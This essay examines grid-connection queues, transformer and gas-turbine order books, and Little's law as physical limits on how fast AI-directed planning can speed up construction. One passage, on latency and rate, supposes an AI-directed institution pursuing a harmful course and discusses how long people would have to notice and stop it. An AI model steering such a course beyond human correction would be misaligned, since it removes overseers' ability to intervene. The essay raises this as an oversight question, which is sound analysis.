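# Physical lead times for factories, grid connections and equipment as limits on AI speed

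## What a lead time consists of

A lead time is the time from ordering or applying for something to having it in working use. It can be a few hours for a new version of a computer program, but it is months or years for a large electrical transformer, a chip factory or a connection to the power grid. If AI systems plan and decide much faster than people do, how much shorter can the lead times for buildings, machines and power lines become?

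In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected both the view that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days and the view that it would add very little. High on his list of limiting factors was the speed of the outside world. Cells and hardware run at their own pace, experiments often have to be done in sequence, and a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. He offered the list as a guess, though, and applied it mainly to fields such as medicine, leaving manufacturing and energy aside. Finding the minimum for a factory or a power line requires examining the steps that make up its lead time.

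### Queues, work and waiting for other parts

A lead time consists of queue time, process time and time spent waiting for other parts of the same project. During queue time, the item waits its turn to be worked on. During process time, people or machines study, make, build or test it. An item can also be finished but have to wait for the rest of the project, as when a transformer sits in a yard because the site has no foundation for it.

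Lead-time figures often combine these, and they are measured from different starting points. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Christiano and Todd, 1996) compares two older surveys of industrial investment projects that differ in this way. Mayer (1960) measured from when a firm first drew up plans, and found that projects took 22 months on average, including 7 months before construction began. Krainer (1968) measured from when the company's board approved the project. The firm had presumably done much of its planning by then, so his figures understate how long planning takes.

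### The critical path

Most projects consist of several chains of steps that run in parallel. The critical path is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest. According to *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, this path determines the earliest date the whole program can finish. The critical path method dates from the late 1950s. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) complained that planners were trying to consider technology, sequence, durations, delivery dates and cost all at once. Their first step was to separate planning from scheduling.

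In an example with invented numbers, a small plant needs a building, a transformer and a grid connection. Work on all three starts on the same day, and once all three are complete, engineers need another 3 months to connect and test everything.

| Chain | Steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Building | design 6, construction 14 | 20 |
| Transformer | specification 2, wait for a factory slot 24, making and testing 8, transport 2 | 36 |
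| Grid connection | wait for a study 18, study 6, line and substation work 18 | 42 |

The grid connection is the longest chain, so the plant opens in month 45. If software halves the design time, the building is ready in month 17 instead of month 20, but the plant still opens in month 45. If the grid company clears its study queue, the grid chain shrinks from 42 months to 24, but the plant opens only 6 months sooner, in month 39, because the transformer is now the longest chain. Also removing the wait for a factory slot brings the opening forward to month 27, though removing that wait alone would have saved no time.

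The example so far assumes that the buyer orders the transformer on day one. A more cautious buyer might wait for the study to end, because the resulting contract (the interconnection agreement) settles what equipment the connection needs. That buyer orders in month 24, receives the transformer in month 60 and opens in month 63. The extra 18 months come entirely from waiting to avoid the risk of ordering the wrong equipment. A planner who could predict the study's result well enough to order early would save that time.

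### Little's law

Queue time follows from simple arithmetic, which John Little proved in general form in 1961. He looked back on the result in Little (2011), *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*. Little's law is usually written

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. Factory managers generally use throughput, the number of items completed in a given period, in place of the arrival rate. The average wait is then the number of items in the system divided by throughput.

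To prove Little's law, suppose the system is empty at the start and end of a period of length T. Let N be the number of items that arrive during the period, and let A be the area under the graph of the number of items in the system over time. The average number present is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average wait is A/N, so the arrival rate times the average wait equals the average number present. Little's physical explanation is that an item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time, so A measures both the number of items present over time and their total waiting time.

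Suppose a factory completes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order, including those in production. The average time from order to delivery is 300/100, or 3 years. If each transformer takes 6 months to make, about 50 are in production at any moment and the other 250 are waiting to start. Five-sixths of the lead time is therefore spent in the queue. Order backlogs have lengthened lead times for large gas turbines in the same way.

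Doubling the number of transformers this factory starts each year shortens a new customer's wait far more than halving the time it takes to make each one. If engineers cut the making time from 6 months to 3 but the factory still starts only 100 units a year, a new customer, served in turn, waits 33 months instead of 36. If the making time stays at 6 months but the factory starts 200 units a year, the 250 orders ahead of the customer clear in 15 months, and the customer gets a transformer after 21.

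Little's law also holds regardless of the order in which customers are served. A data centre that pays to jump the queue shortens its own wait, but if the transformers are alike and output stays the same, the other customers together wait longer by the same amount. An AI agent that negotiates quickly could get its buyer a better place in the queue, but if every buyer has such an agent, the average wait stays the same.

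Little's law describes averages over a past period. In Little's words, "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business." Dividing today's order book by today's output gives a fair estimate of a new customer's wait only if output holds steady and customers don't cancel. If a factory receives 150 orders a year and completes 100, each year its order book grows by 50 and the wait by six months.

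Queues form even where capacity is sufficient on average, because arrivals bunch together and some jobs take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model, with one server and random arrivals and service times, the average time in the system is the service time divided by the fraction of capacity that is idle. At 80 percent utilisation that is five times the service time, and at 95 percent it is twenty times. For this reason, the designer of a hospital staffing system in an example Little reports recommends 10 to 20 percent more staff than the bare minimum. A manufacturer with similar slack would have short queues but would pay for machines that stand idle for part of the year.

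### How much of the time is planning

If AI speeds up planning and leaves everything else alone, the gain depends on how much of the lead time planning takes up. Let planning be a share p of the total and let it become s times faster. The project as a whole then becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. With Mayer's 7 months out of 22, even instantaneous planning would make the project only about 1.5 times faster.

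In more recent data on US commercial buildings, planning takes up a larger share of the lead time. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2025), in *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, followed individual projects from 2003 to 2024. Projects that reached construction had spent an average of about 1.5 years in planning, weighted toward larger projects, and construction took roughly as long. If planning is half of the lead time, making it a hundred times faster makes the whole project just under twice as fast.

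I would treat the one-half as rough.

*Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) used similar data for 1999 to 2010 and found an unweighted average planning period of about 17 months, but more than 28 months when projects were weighted by construction cost. Planning times also differ greatly by place. Glancy and colleagues report averages of around a year in most large Californian cities, about double the figure for a typical large city in Texas. The mix of buildings may explain some of this gap, but Millar and colleagues found that regulation helps explain the variation in their own data.

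Not all of this "planning" is work that a faster planner could finish sooner. In the data that Glancy and colleagues used, the planning phase runs from the first concept, before the developer has hired an architect, through design and final approvals to the collection of bids. Developers abandon nearly half of all projects during this phase, and they abandon fewer when property prices rise. Once construction begins, they complete more than 99 percent. For some of the months in planning, the developer probably has finished drawings and is waiting to see how the market moves. On the other hand, the formula leaves out any time that better planning could save during construction, for instance by having materials on site when the crews need them.

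### The floor

Three things can shorten a lead time. Better planning removes idle gaps, puts steps in a better order and shortens studies and designs. More capacity, such as extra factories, crews or engineers, shortens queues. New technology changes the steps, so a part takes less time to make or the project no longer needs it.

The floor is the lead time that remains under present technology when planning is perfect, money is plentiful and there is no queue. Money matters because builders can often shorten the work by paying for extra shifts, more cranes or air freight. Project managers call this crashing an activity, and *Linear programming*, an article in *Project Management Quarterly*, presents a model for finding a crashing strategy for a whole project.

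For the invented plant, suppose that perfect planning cuts design, specification and study to almost nothing, and that both queues disappear. Extra crews shorten construction from 14 months to 10, the line and substation work from 18 to 12, and the final connection and testing from 3 to 2. The transformer still takes 8 months to make and test and 2 to transport. The longest chain is now the 12 months of grid work, followed by the 2 months of connection and testing, so the plant opens in month 14 instead of month 45, about three times faster. Making the planner another hundred times faster would not change the opening date, because planning already takes almost no time.

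A single favoured project can get close to its minimum lead time by going to the front of every queue. Projects across a whole economy can get close to theirs only if capacity grows, and new capacity, such as a second transformer factory, has its own lead time. Extra capacity also helps only if it is added where there is a shortage. In Little's hospital example, a ward short of nurses gains nothing from extra doctors, because patients still wait for nurses while the doctors stand idle.

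New technology can shorten even the minimum lead time. Amodei expects constraints that are hard in the short run to loosen later as intelligence finds ways around them, except for physical laws. But engineers have to test a new process and build the equipment for it before it can shorten lead times, so the first round of construction is still subject to the current minimum.

### Latency and rate

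Latency is the time until the first unit arrives. Rate is the number of units that arrive in each period after that. A supplier with a long latency can still have a very high rate. For example, a factory might take 3 years to build and then make 1,000 machines a year, while a workshop delivers its first machines after 6 months and makes 20 a year. At the end of year three, the workshop has made 50 machines and the factory none. A year later, the workshop has made 70 and the factory 1,000.

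Ten identical factories started on the same day take no longer to build than one, provided there are enough crews, machines and materials for all ten. If a shortage of people to design and manage the other nine had been holding them back, faster planning might greatly increase the number that open with the first factory, but do little to bring forward its opening date.

Latency and rate both affect how long people have to correct a mistake. An AI-directed institution, meaning a firm or public body whose plans and routine decisions come mainly from AI systems, might set out on a harmful course that requires new plants or power lines. The time for correction runs from when people can notice the harm to when they can no longer undo it without unacceptable losses. Latency affects how long the project stays at the stage of permits, orders and half-finished buildings, and rate affects how quickly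 the harm grows once the first plant is running. If the course needs only existing equipment, there is no construction delay, and even a long delay helps only if someone is watching and has the power to stop the work.

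## How long projects wait for a grid connection

The grid connection was the longest chain in the previous section's invented plant, and it is often long in practice. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a review by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks connection requests, reports that US power plants that began operating in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of 5.5 years earlier. For plants that began operating in the first half of 2026, the median was 4.8 years. Both figures run from the request to commercial operation, so they include the time spent building the plant as well as the wait for permission to connect it.

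### From application to operation

Seven regional grid operators run the transmission system in much of the United States, and individual utilities run the rest. Their rules differ, but a developer who wants to connect a large power plant or battery goes through roughly the same steps everywhere. This process is called interconnection.

1. **Application.** The developer files a request, pays deposits and shows that it controls the land. Under current federal rules it needs 90 percent of the site at this point and all of it by the facilities study.
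2. **Cluster study.** The grid operator groups the requests from one application window and models their combined effect on the grid.
3. **Restudy.** Some developers see their share of the costs and withdraw. The operator then repeats the calculation for those who remain.
4. **Facilities study.** Engineers specify the new equipment in detail and refine the cost estimate.
5. **Agreement.** The developer signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the equipment, the cost and the dates.
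6. **Upgrades and construction.** The company that owns the transmission lines builds the network upgrades, such as a new line or a larger substation, while the developer builds the plant.
7. **Operation.** After testing, the plant starts selling power.

The standard federal procedure allows up to 480 days for grid connection studies, and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, has a nominal timeline of about one year. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) found that MISO's study cycles have actually taken three to four years. The report, which the consultancies Grid Strategies and Brattle wrote for a trade association of clean-energy companies, reviews all seven regional operators.

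### What the studies calculate

Engineers start with a computer model of the grid as they expect it to look when the new plants open. They add the proposed plants and run a power-flow calculation, which gives the voltage at each point and the power on each line. They check for overloaded lines and for voltages outside the permitted range, both in normal conditions and with a line or generator out of service. If they find a problem, they add an upgrade to the model and run the calculation again, repeating this until no problems remain. Then they divide the cost of the upgrades among the plants.

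For a single line, a common approximation is

F = F₀ + h₁P₁ + h₂P₂ + …

where F₀ is the flow without the new plants, P₁ is the output of the first plant, and h₁ is the fraction of that output that travels over this line.

Suppose a line can carry 300 MW and already carries 240 MW in the worst hour. Three developers each propose a 100 MW plant, and 40 percent of each plant's output would flow over the line. The flow would be 240 + 3 × 40 = 360 MW, so the line needs an upgrade. If the upgrade costs $60 million, each developer owes $20 million. One decides this is too much and withdraws. The flow falls to 320 MW, still an overload, and the two remaining developers now owe $30 million each. If a second developer then withdraws, the flow falls to 280 MW, the line needs no upgrade and the last developer owes nothing.

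Each withdrawal in this example changes the study results for the remaining developers, and the last one learns its true cost only after two restudies. Real clusters contain hundreds of plants. MISO's 2022 cluster was larger than the region's total electricity demand. In mid-2024 SPP, which runs the grid in the Great Plains, was still restudying clusters from every year from 2018 to 2023. It stopped reviewing new applications because it could no longer tell what grid to assume when studying them.

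Developers also file requests for projects they may never build, partly because in most regions they can't find out what a connection will cost until their request is being studied. Several operators now use faster software, which shortens each round of calculation but doesn't stop developers from withdrawing and setting off another.

SPP is trying to remove the cause of long waits. It will plan transmission capacity in advance, publish a list of locations where projects can connect, and charge a fixed fee per megawatt to connect there. SPP expects to take 180 days from the close of an application window to a signed agreement, compared with at least 12 months under its old process. It hasn't yet announced the fee, and if the fee is too high, few developers will use the scheme.

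### How solid are the medians?

The longest public series comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) compiles data from 56 grid operators and utilities. The waits in the table below run from the connection request to commercial operation.

| Plants that began operating in | Median wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 months | Rand and colleagues |
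| 2015 | 36 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2024 | 55 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2025 | 5.5 years (66 months) | Interconnection.fyi |
| First half of 2026 | 4.8 years (about 58 months) | Interconnection.fyi |

The rise since 2008 is too large to be an artifact of the data, but the smaller changes at the end of the table are less certain.

Advanced Energy United's press release *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026) gives a competing figure for 2025, a median of 60 months in the queue, up from 20 months in 2005. The press release doesn't explain its method, but the report it announces draws on Berkeley Lab's data, so the figure probably does too. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, Berkeley Lab itself found that the wait in 2025 exceeded five years in the regions with available data.

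The gap between 60 and 66 months could come entirely from differences in which plants have usable dates. Berkeley Lab had start and finish dates for only 72 percent of the operating plants in its 2025 edition, and 55 percent of its sample for 2024 came from Texas, where connections are faster. If every Texan plant took 40 months and every other plant took 70, cutting Texas's share of the sample from 55 to 45 percent would raise the median from 40 months to 70 without any plant becoming slower. Real waits vary more, so the jump would be smaller.

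Berkeley Lab's successive editions differ in the same way. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2024) put the median wait for plants finished in 2023 at nearly five years. A year later, with more dates available, the lab said the median had continued to rise, reaching 55 months, which implies that it had revised its 2023 figure down. I wouldn't read much into a six-month gap between two sources, or into half a year of data from one of them.

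A larger problem is that these medians cover only the plants that developers finished. Interconnection.fyi counted 408 projects that began operating in 2025, 4,061 that withdrew that year and 10,027 that were still in the queue at the end of it. The 5.5-year figure leaves out how long the other 14,000 had waited or would have had to wait. Only 13 percent of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn.

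The queue held an average of about 2,120 GW during 2025, and 783 GW left it, of which 733 GW was withdrawn and only 50 GW went into operation. By Little's law, dividing the average queue size by the yearly departures gives an average stay of about 2.7 years for all capacity in the queue. This is half the median for finished plants, because most of the capacity that leaves the queue is withdrawn. The estimate is rough because the queue was shrinking.

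The medians also reflect past conditions. A plant that opened in early 2026 after a 4.8-year wait applied around mid-2021, under the rules and with the competitors of that time. A developer who applies today could face a longer or shorter wait.

### Before and after the agreement

The wait has two parts, before and after the interconnection agreement is signed, and they have different causes. According to Berkeley Lab's figures for 2025, the median time from request to agreement was well over three years. For the time from agreement to operation, Rand and colleagues found medians of 11 months for plants built in 2007, 19 months for 2015 and 35 months for 2024. These later-stage medians are based on only 1,161 plants, which aren't the same plants as in the request-to-agreement figure.

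Much of the time before the agreement seems to come from procedure and queueing. Plants under 5 MW reached an agreement in a median of 12 months, and plants of 5 to 20 MW in 18 months. For larger plants, which go through the longer federal procedure, the median was about 30 months regardless of size. If engineering work caused most of the delay, a plant of several hundred megawatts should take longer than one of 30 MW. Small plants also cause fewer problems on the grid, which may explain part of the difference.

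In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect without first upgrading the wider network. Since 2010, the average time from request to agreement there has been about 23 months, compared with 35 months elsewhere for the most similar kind of service. The drawback is that ERCOT orders plants to cut their output when lines are full, so they may be unable to sell some of their power.

After the agreement, the obstacles are mostly physical or legal. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the supply of electrical equipment, the construction of network upgrades and local permits are "becoming just as binding" as the connection process itself. They cite two operators that record the reasons for delay:

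- In MISO, transmission owners account for about 40 percent of delays, regulation for 18 percent, power-purchase contracts for 11 percent, and supply chains and economic problems for 8 percent each. The rest is "other".
- In PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, permitting accounts for 29 percent of changes to construction milestones, supply chains for 23 percent and testing for 9 percent. Other problems on the generator's side make up 28 percent, and other problems on the transmission owner's side 11 percent.

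The categories don't match, so we can't tell from the lists whether supply chains are worse in PJM. The lists do suggest that no single fix would clear the backlog. Some developers also delay by choice, for instance when they have no buyer for their power. In California, solar plants finished since 2018 typically needed more than four years after the agreement, which Rand and colleagues attribute largely to procurement, permits and unfinished transmission lines.

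Network upgrades can take longer than everything else. MISO and SPP have planned five high-voltage projects along their shared border, which should make room for 28.6 GW of new plants. Federal regulators ruled on how to charge for these lines in November 2024, and the operators expect the lines to enter service between 2031 and 2034. The wait is roughly six to ten years from the ruling, plus the planning time before it.

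Moving a project to the front of the queue helps little if the power line it needs doesn't exist. In 2025 PJM chose 51 projects for a fast track because they looked able to open soon. PJM then found that nine of them faced upgrade costs of around $90 million or more each, and one faced $1.3 billion. Developers have since withdrawn 28 percent of the fast-track capacity, about the same share as in ordinary rounds.

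A project takes roughly three years to reach the agreement and another three after it, although these figures are medians from different groups of plants and don't strictly add up. If the studies took six months, as SPP hopes, the total would fall from six years to three and a half, making the project about 1.7 times faster. Instantaneous studies would cut it to three years, and any further gain would have to come from shortening the time after the agreement.

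Better planning could help there too. A developer who trusts the first cost estimate can order equipment and apply for permits before signing, much as the buyer in the previous section could order a transformer before the grid study ended. But most of the delays that MISO and PJM list involve other people's decisions or things that someone has to build.

### Has Order 2023 worked?

In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, issued Order 2023 to deal with the backlog. The order replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". It requires cluster studies, larger deposits and proof of control over the site, and it penalises grid operators that miss study deadlines. The order aims to keep weak projects out of the queue or get them to leave early, before their withdrawal changes the study results for other projects.

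Projects are withdrawing from the queue earlier. Those that withdrew in 2024 had spent a median of 40 months in it, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 21 months in the first half of 2026. Interconnection.fyi concludes that the order "appears to be working".

I think this is partly right, but several other things happened at the same time.

2024 was a poor baseline for the median time to withdrawal. Rand and colleagues suggest that Order 2023 and other reforms prompted some old, weak projects to leave that year. Such withdrawals raise the median, which then falls once the old projects are gone, even if new applicants behave as before.

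Withdrawals also depend on the timing of study rounds. Many of those in early 2026 came from young clusters in MISO and SPP. In SPP, 126 projects withdrew in May after seeing their first results, and the application window for their cluster had closed only in March 2025. SPP's version of the Order 2023 rules doesn't apply until the next cluster. The MISO cluster is the first under the order, but MISO had also added its own withdrawal penalties and a cap on cluster size.

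Some reforms predate the order. PJM won approval for its new process in late 2022 and stopped reviewing new requests for about four years while it worked through the old ones. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports that PJM's queue shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, but that more than 200 GW of new projects had qualified for its next round by then. Over the same period, the queue in Texas, where the order doesn't apply, grew from 245 GW to 421 GW.

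Projects also left the queue for financial and political reasons. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) links the wave of withdrawals in late 2025 partly to changes in federal tax law, and Wilson also points to federal policies that held back offshore wind.

In spring 2026 PJM removed 353 old requests whose owners hadn't reapplied under the new rules. The requests dated from 2022 and 2023, so all had waited longer than 21 months. Without these removals, the median for early 2026 would probably have been even lower.

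Earlier withdrawals should mean fewer late restudies, which helps the projects that stay. But as of June 2026, Campbell and colleagues saw no strong evidence that projects were getting connected faster. The later drop from 5.5 to 4.8 years is encouraging, but the typical plant in that group had applied two years before the order existed. More than 40 percent of projects still withdraw after signing an agreement, when withdrawing disrupts other projects' plans the most.

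### Data centres and other large users

Data centres and factories, which grid engineers call large loads, also need a connection, but to draw power rather than supply it. Engineers study whether a large load would overload lines, much as they do for projects that supply power, and also whether the region has enough power plants to meet the new demand.

Berkeley Lab's series leaves out these customers, and the evidence on their waits is much weaker. Dominion Energy, which supplies power to northern Virginia's cluster of data centres, said in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years for power. That is one company's estimate for one crowded area and shouldn't be treated as a national median.

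Federal involvement is recent. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write rules for users of more than 20 MW. According to the law firm White & Case, the proposal would standardise deposits, study new users together with new power plants and make users pay the full cost of the network upgrades they need. In December FERC found PJM's rules for users located beside a power plant unreasonable and told PJM to rewrite them, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

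FERC acted more broadly on 18 June 2026, when it sent each regional operator a "show cause" order, which requires the operator to justify its present rules or change them; FERC (2026) is the order to PJM. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) argues that going operator by operator has produced workable rules before and limits the risk of lawsuits. This approach also means that the rules will differ by region. It is too early to see any effect on waiting times, and disputes continue. In August, Utility Dive reported that Microsoft was contesting the terms of service for planned data centres in Wisconsin, and that another developer had accused an Illinois utility of using its monopoly to block a project.

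A large user can sometimes avoid waiting for an upgrade by agreeing to use less power at peak hours. Suppose a substation can carry 500 MW. Existing demand peaks at 450 MW but exceeds 400 MW for only 60 hours a year. A data centre that wants 100 MW at all times has to wait for a bigger substation, because the peak would reach 550 MW. If it agrees to cut its demand by up to 50 MW during those 60 hours, less than 1 percent of the year, it can connect to the existing substation. It could make up the difference with batteries or its own generators, or postpone some of its computing.

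SPP now offers large users a similar conditional connection. It has also created a separate route for a power plant that serves a large user nearby. SPP studies the two together, outside the main queue, and limits the plant's output to what the user needs, so the pair adds little to flows on the rest of the grid. MISO has proposed a similar route for plants that send no power to the grid. It expects agreements within months but would accept only 10 requests per quarter.

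These arrangements save time because they need less new grid, so they are more promising than a faster study of the same upgrade. They don't remove the wait for equipment, since the user still needs transformers and perhaps a gas turbine. They also work best for the first few users. In the example, a second data centre on the same terms would face far more than 60 hours of cuts, because the first would already be using most of the spare capacity.

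### Great Britain and China

Great Britain had a more extreme version of the American problem. It too handled projects in order of application, and by 2025 its queue had passed 700 GW, more than ten times the country's peak demand. Some developers held contracts with connection dates in the late 2030s, but these were promised dates rather than measured waits, so they aren't directly comparable with the American medians. In 2025 the system operator began to reorder the queue in favour of projects that are ready to build and fit the government's energy plan.

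In China, the government does more of the selecting before projects reach the grid company. Provinces allocate much of the large wind and solar capacity under national plans, and state-owned companies plan the lines. China added about 278 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind in 2024, according to the National Energy Administration. Excluding about 118 GW of small solar installations, the total was about 240 GW, nearly five times the 50 GW of all types that went from the American queue into operation in 2025.

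This comparison measures throughput, and high throughput doesn't prove that each Chinese project has a short lead time. Planning also didn't always ensure that lines were ready when new plants were. In 2015 and 2016 China wasted more than a tenth of its potential wind power, partly because developers had finished wind farms before there were enough lines to carry the electricity.

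## Order books and buyer surveys for transformers and gas turbines

A developer who ordered a power plant's main transformer in mid-2025 could expect to wait about 33 months for it. That is almost as long as the median of 35 months between interconnection agreement and operation for US plants that opened in 2024. Large gas turbines take longer, and their manufacturers are now signing contracts for delivery in the 2030s.

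Order books and buyer surveys are weaker evidence than the grid-connection records, which give dates for plants that actually opened, because they don't record actual deliveries. The main figures for transformers come from surveys of how long a buyer ordering now should expect to wait. Gas turbine manufacturers publish the size of their order books, and their executives sometimes mention the years for which they are promising delivery. Customers can cancel orders, factories can fall behind, and a promise to deliver a turbine in 2031 can't be checked until then.

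### Transformers

The 33-month figure comes from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for the second quarter of 2025, reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Lead times averaged 144 weeks, or about 33 months, for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage to that of the transmission grid. They averaged 128 weeks, or about 29 months, for power transformers, the large units in substations, and 44 weeks for switchgear, which switches circuits and cuts them off during a fault. US demand had grown since 2019 by 274 percent for step-up units and 119 percent for power transformers.

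Those averages are more than a year old, but later orders give little reason to think waits have shortened. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova (2026), an American company that makes grid equipment as well as turbines, took in about 1.7 times as much in new grid-equipment orders as it earned from sales. Its North American equipment orders were roughly four times those of a year earlier. The company doesn't report transformer orders separately, so these numbers can't replace a new survey.

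Buyers outside the United States also face long waits. For its 2025 report *Building the Future Transmission Grid*, the International Energy Agency surveyed the industry and found waits of up to four years for large power transformers. That figure is the top of a range, so it isn't directly comparable with Wood Mackenzie's averages.

Patrick Tarver, who brokers transformers through his firm Bolt Electrical, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months, less than half of Wood Mackenzie's average lead time.

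Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because Tarver counts from approval of the initial engineering drawings, when the buyer has already been waiting. But design and approval would have to take 15 months to explain the whole difference. His figure is also for a standard unit, whereas many large transformers are custom designs, and he buys from factories around the world. A US utility may be unable to use some of those factories because of its approved supplier list or because of testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content rules. Federal tax rules also discourage Chinese-linked parts in projects that rely on federal incentives.

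Tarver thinks the real bottleneck is how utilities buy, and that their qualification rules and internal hierarchies keep alternative suppliers from reaching the people who could approve a purchase. He typically adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price, so he gains if buyers believe him, and he gives no list of past deliveries. Still, he could be right about his own delivery times even if the shortage is real. Some factories have shorter queues than others, and a broker who knows which ones can deliver faster than average. If every utility ordered from those factories, their queues would lengthen too.

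Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. A shortfall that large would add about five months to the wait for each year it lasted. If later surveys don't show waits growing that fast, either buyers are postponing projects and running old transformers longer, or the estimate is too high.

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new North American transformer capacity since 2023. Siemens Energy expects to start production at a $150 million plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a Virginia plant that should be the country's largest for power transformers by 2028. These plants will do little for buyers who need a transformer in 2026. Expanding an existing factory can be much cheaper than building a new one. Virginia Transformer expects a $40 million project in Georgia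 to raise output there by 70 percent.

Existing factories abroad can help sooner. In the first half of 2026 GE Vernova took $800 million of US transformer orders that it will fill from its factories around the world. It could do this only after buying out its partner in Prolec, a transformer maker with a large North American business. Software that matches orders to free production slots could send more orders to factories abroad, though tariffs and technical standards would limit how many.

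### Dividing the order book by output

A gas turbine burns gas to turn a shaft, which drives a generator. The largest, called heavy-duty turbines, supply whole power stations. At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract, including 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations, for which customers pay to hold a future place in the production schedule. About 80 percent of the total was for traditional customers and 20 percent for data centres.

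GE Vernova's order book for gas turbines had more than doubled in a year. It rose from 55 GW to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and to 83 GW by the end of that year (GE Vernova, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the company signed 20 GW of new contracts and shipped 3 GW.

GE Vernova planned to raise its output from about 3 GW to 5 GW a quarter (20 GW a year) starting in July 2026. At that rate, 116 GW would take 5.8 years to build. But the company also plans to reach 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, so the actual time should be shorter. The table below assumes 27 GW for 2029, halfway between the two targets.

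| Period | Planned output | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 to December 2027 | 30 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 62 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 35 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW |
| First two months of 2031 | 5 GW | 0 |

On this schedule the factories finish the existing contracts after about 4.7 years. If output stays at 24 GW in 2029, they finish about a month later.

The calculation assumes that every reservation becomes an order. If half of them lapse, the remaining 85 GW take about 3.6 years, and if all of them lapse, the firm orders alone take two and a half years. Mass cancellation looks unlikely at present. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter. But GE Vernova accepts a firm order only when the customer has a credible schedule, including a gas pipeline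 and a construction contractor. Some of the customers holding the remaining 63 GW of reservations may never meet those conditions.

The division also assumes that the company fills contracts one after another and that a new customer joins at the back. But each contract has an agreed delivery date, and a customer whose site won't be ready until 2031 has no use for a turbine in 2029, which leaves some earlier slots open. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the company was still selling slots for 2030, between three and four years away, as well as for 2031 and 2032. So the division gives a reasonable idea of how much work the factories have left, but it can overstate the wait for the earliest free slot.

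The 4.7-year figure also understates the wait for power, because it ends when the last turbine leaves the factory and excludes installation. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that it could take another 18 months at the site to bring a heavy-duty turbine into service. A customer whose turbine ships after 4.7 years would then have power after a little over six years.

Expansion hasn't yet caught up with demand. Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026) reports that GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract at the end of September 2026. Strazik expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which would take a little over five years to build under the same production plan. The queue would be slightly longer than in mid-2026, even though the company would be making turbines much faster.

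### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Siemens Energy, GE Vernova's German competitor, had about 60 GW of gas turbines on order at the end of March 2026. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company expected 90 to 100 GW of commitments, including reservations, by the end of September. GE Vernova's corresponding figures are 53 GW of firm orders and 116 GW including reservations.

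Siemens Energy said it was "booked out" until its 2028 financial year, which begins in October 2027, and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. This wait appears shorter than GE Vernova's, possibly because it excludes reservations, which Siemens Energy turns into firm orders within six to twelve months on average. Slots that look free may therefore already be reserved.

Mitsubishi Power gives delivery times instead of an order book. Javier Cavada, who runs its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that lead times for new installations had risen from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more. The company was signing contracts for delivery in 2031 to 2034, a wait of 4.5 to 8.5 years from mid-2026. Customers may have asked for the later dates, so those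 may not be the earliest available.

All three companies profit when buyers believe that turbines are scarce, since buyers then pay more and commit earlier. But the companies have given investors similar accounts of scarcity, and large customer deposits support this claim. GE Vernova collected so much in down payments in the first half of 2026 that it raised its free cash flow forecast for the year by $5 billion.

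Order books measured in money are much less useful for estimating a wait. dpa's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy's company-wide backlog had reached €164 billion by November 2026, almost four times its yearly revenue. At GE Vernova, about half of the $176 billion backlog in mid-2026 was for services such as maintenance, which customers want spread over many years.

### Why manufacturers expand slowly

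GE Vernova has five years of orders to fill and is adding machines to its existing factories rather than building new ones. It had installed 325 of these machines by July 2026 and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year.

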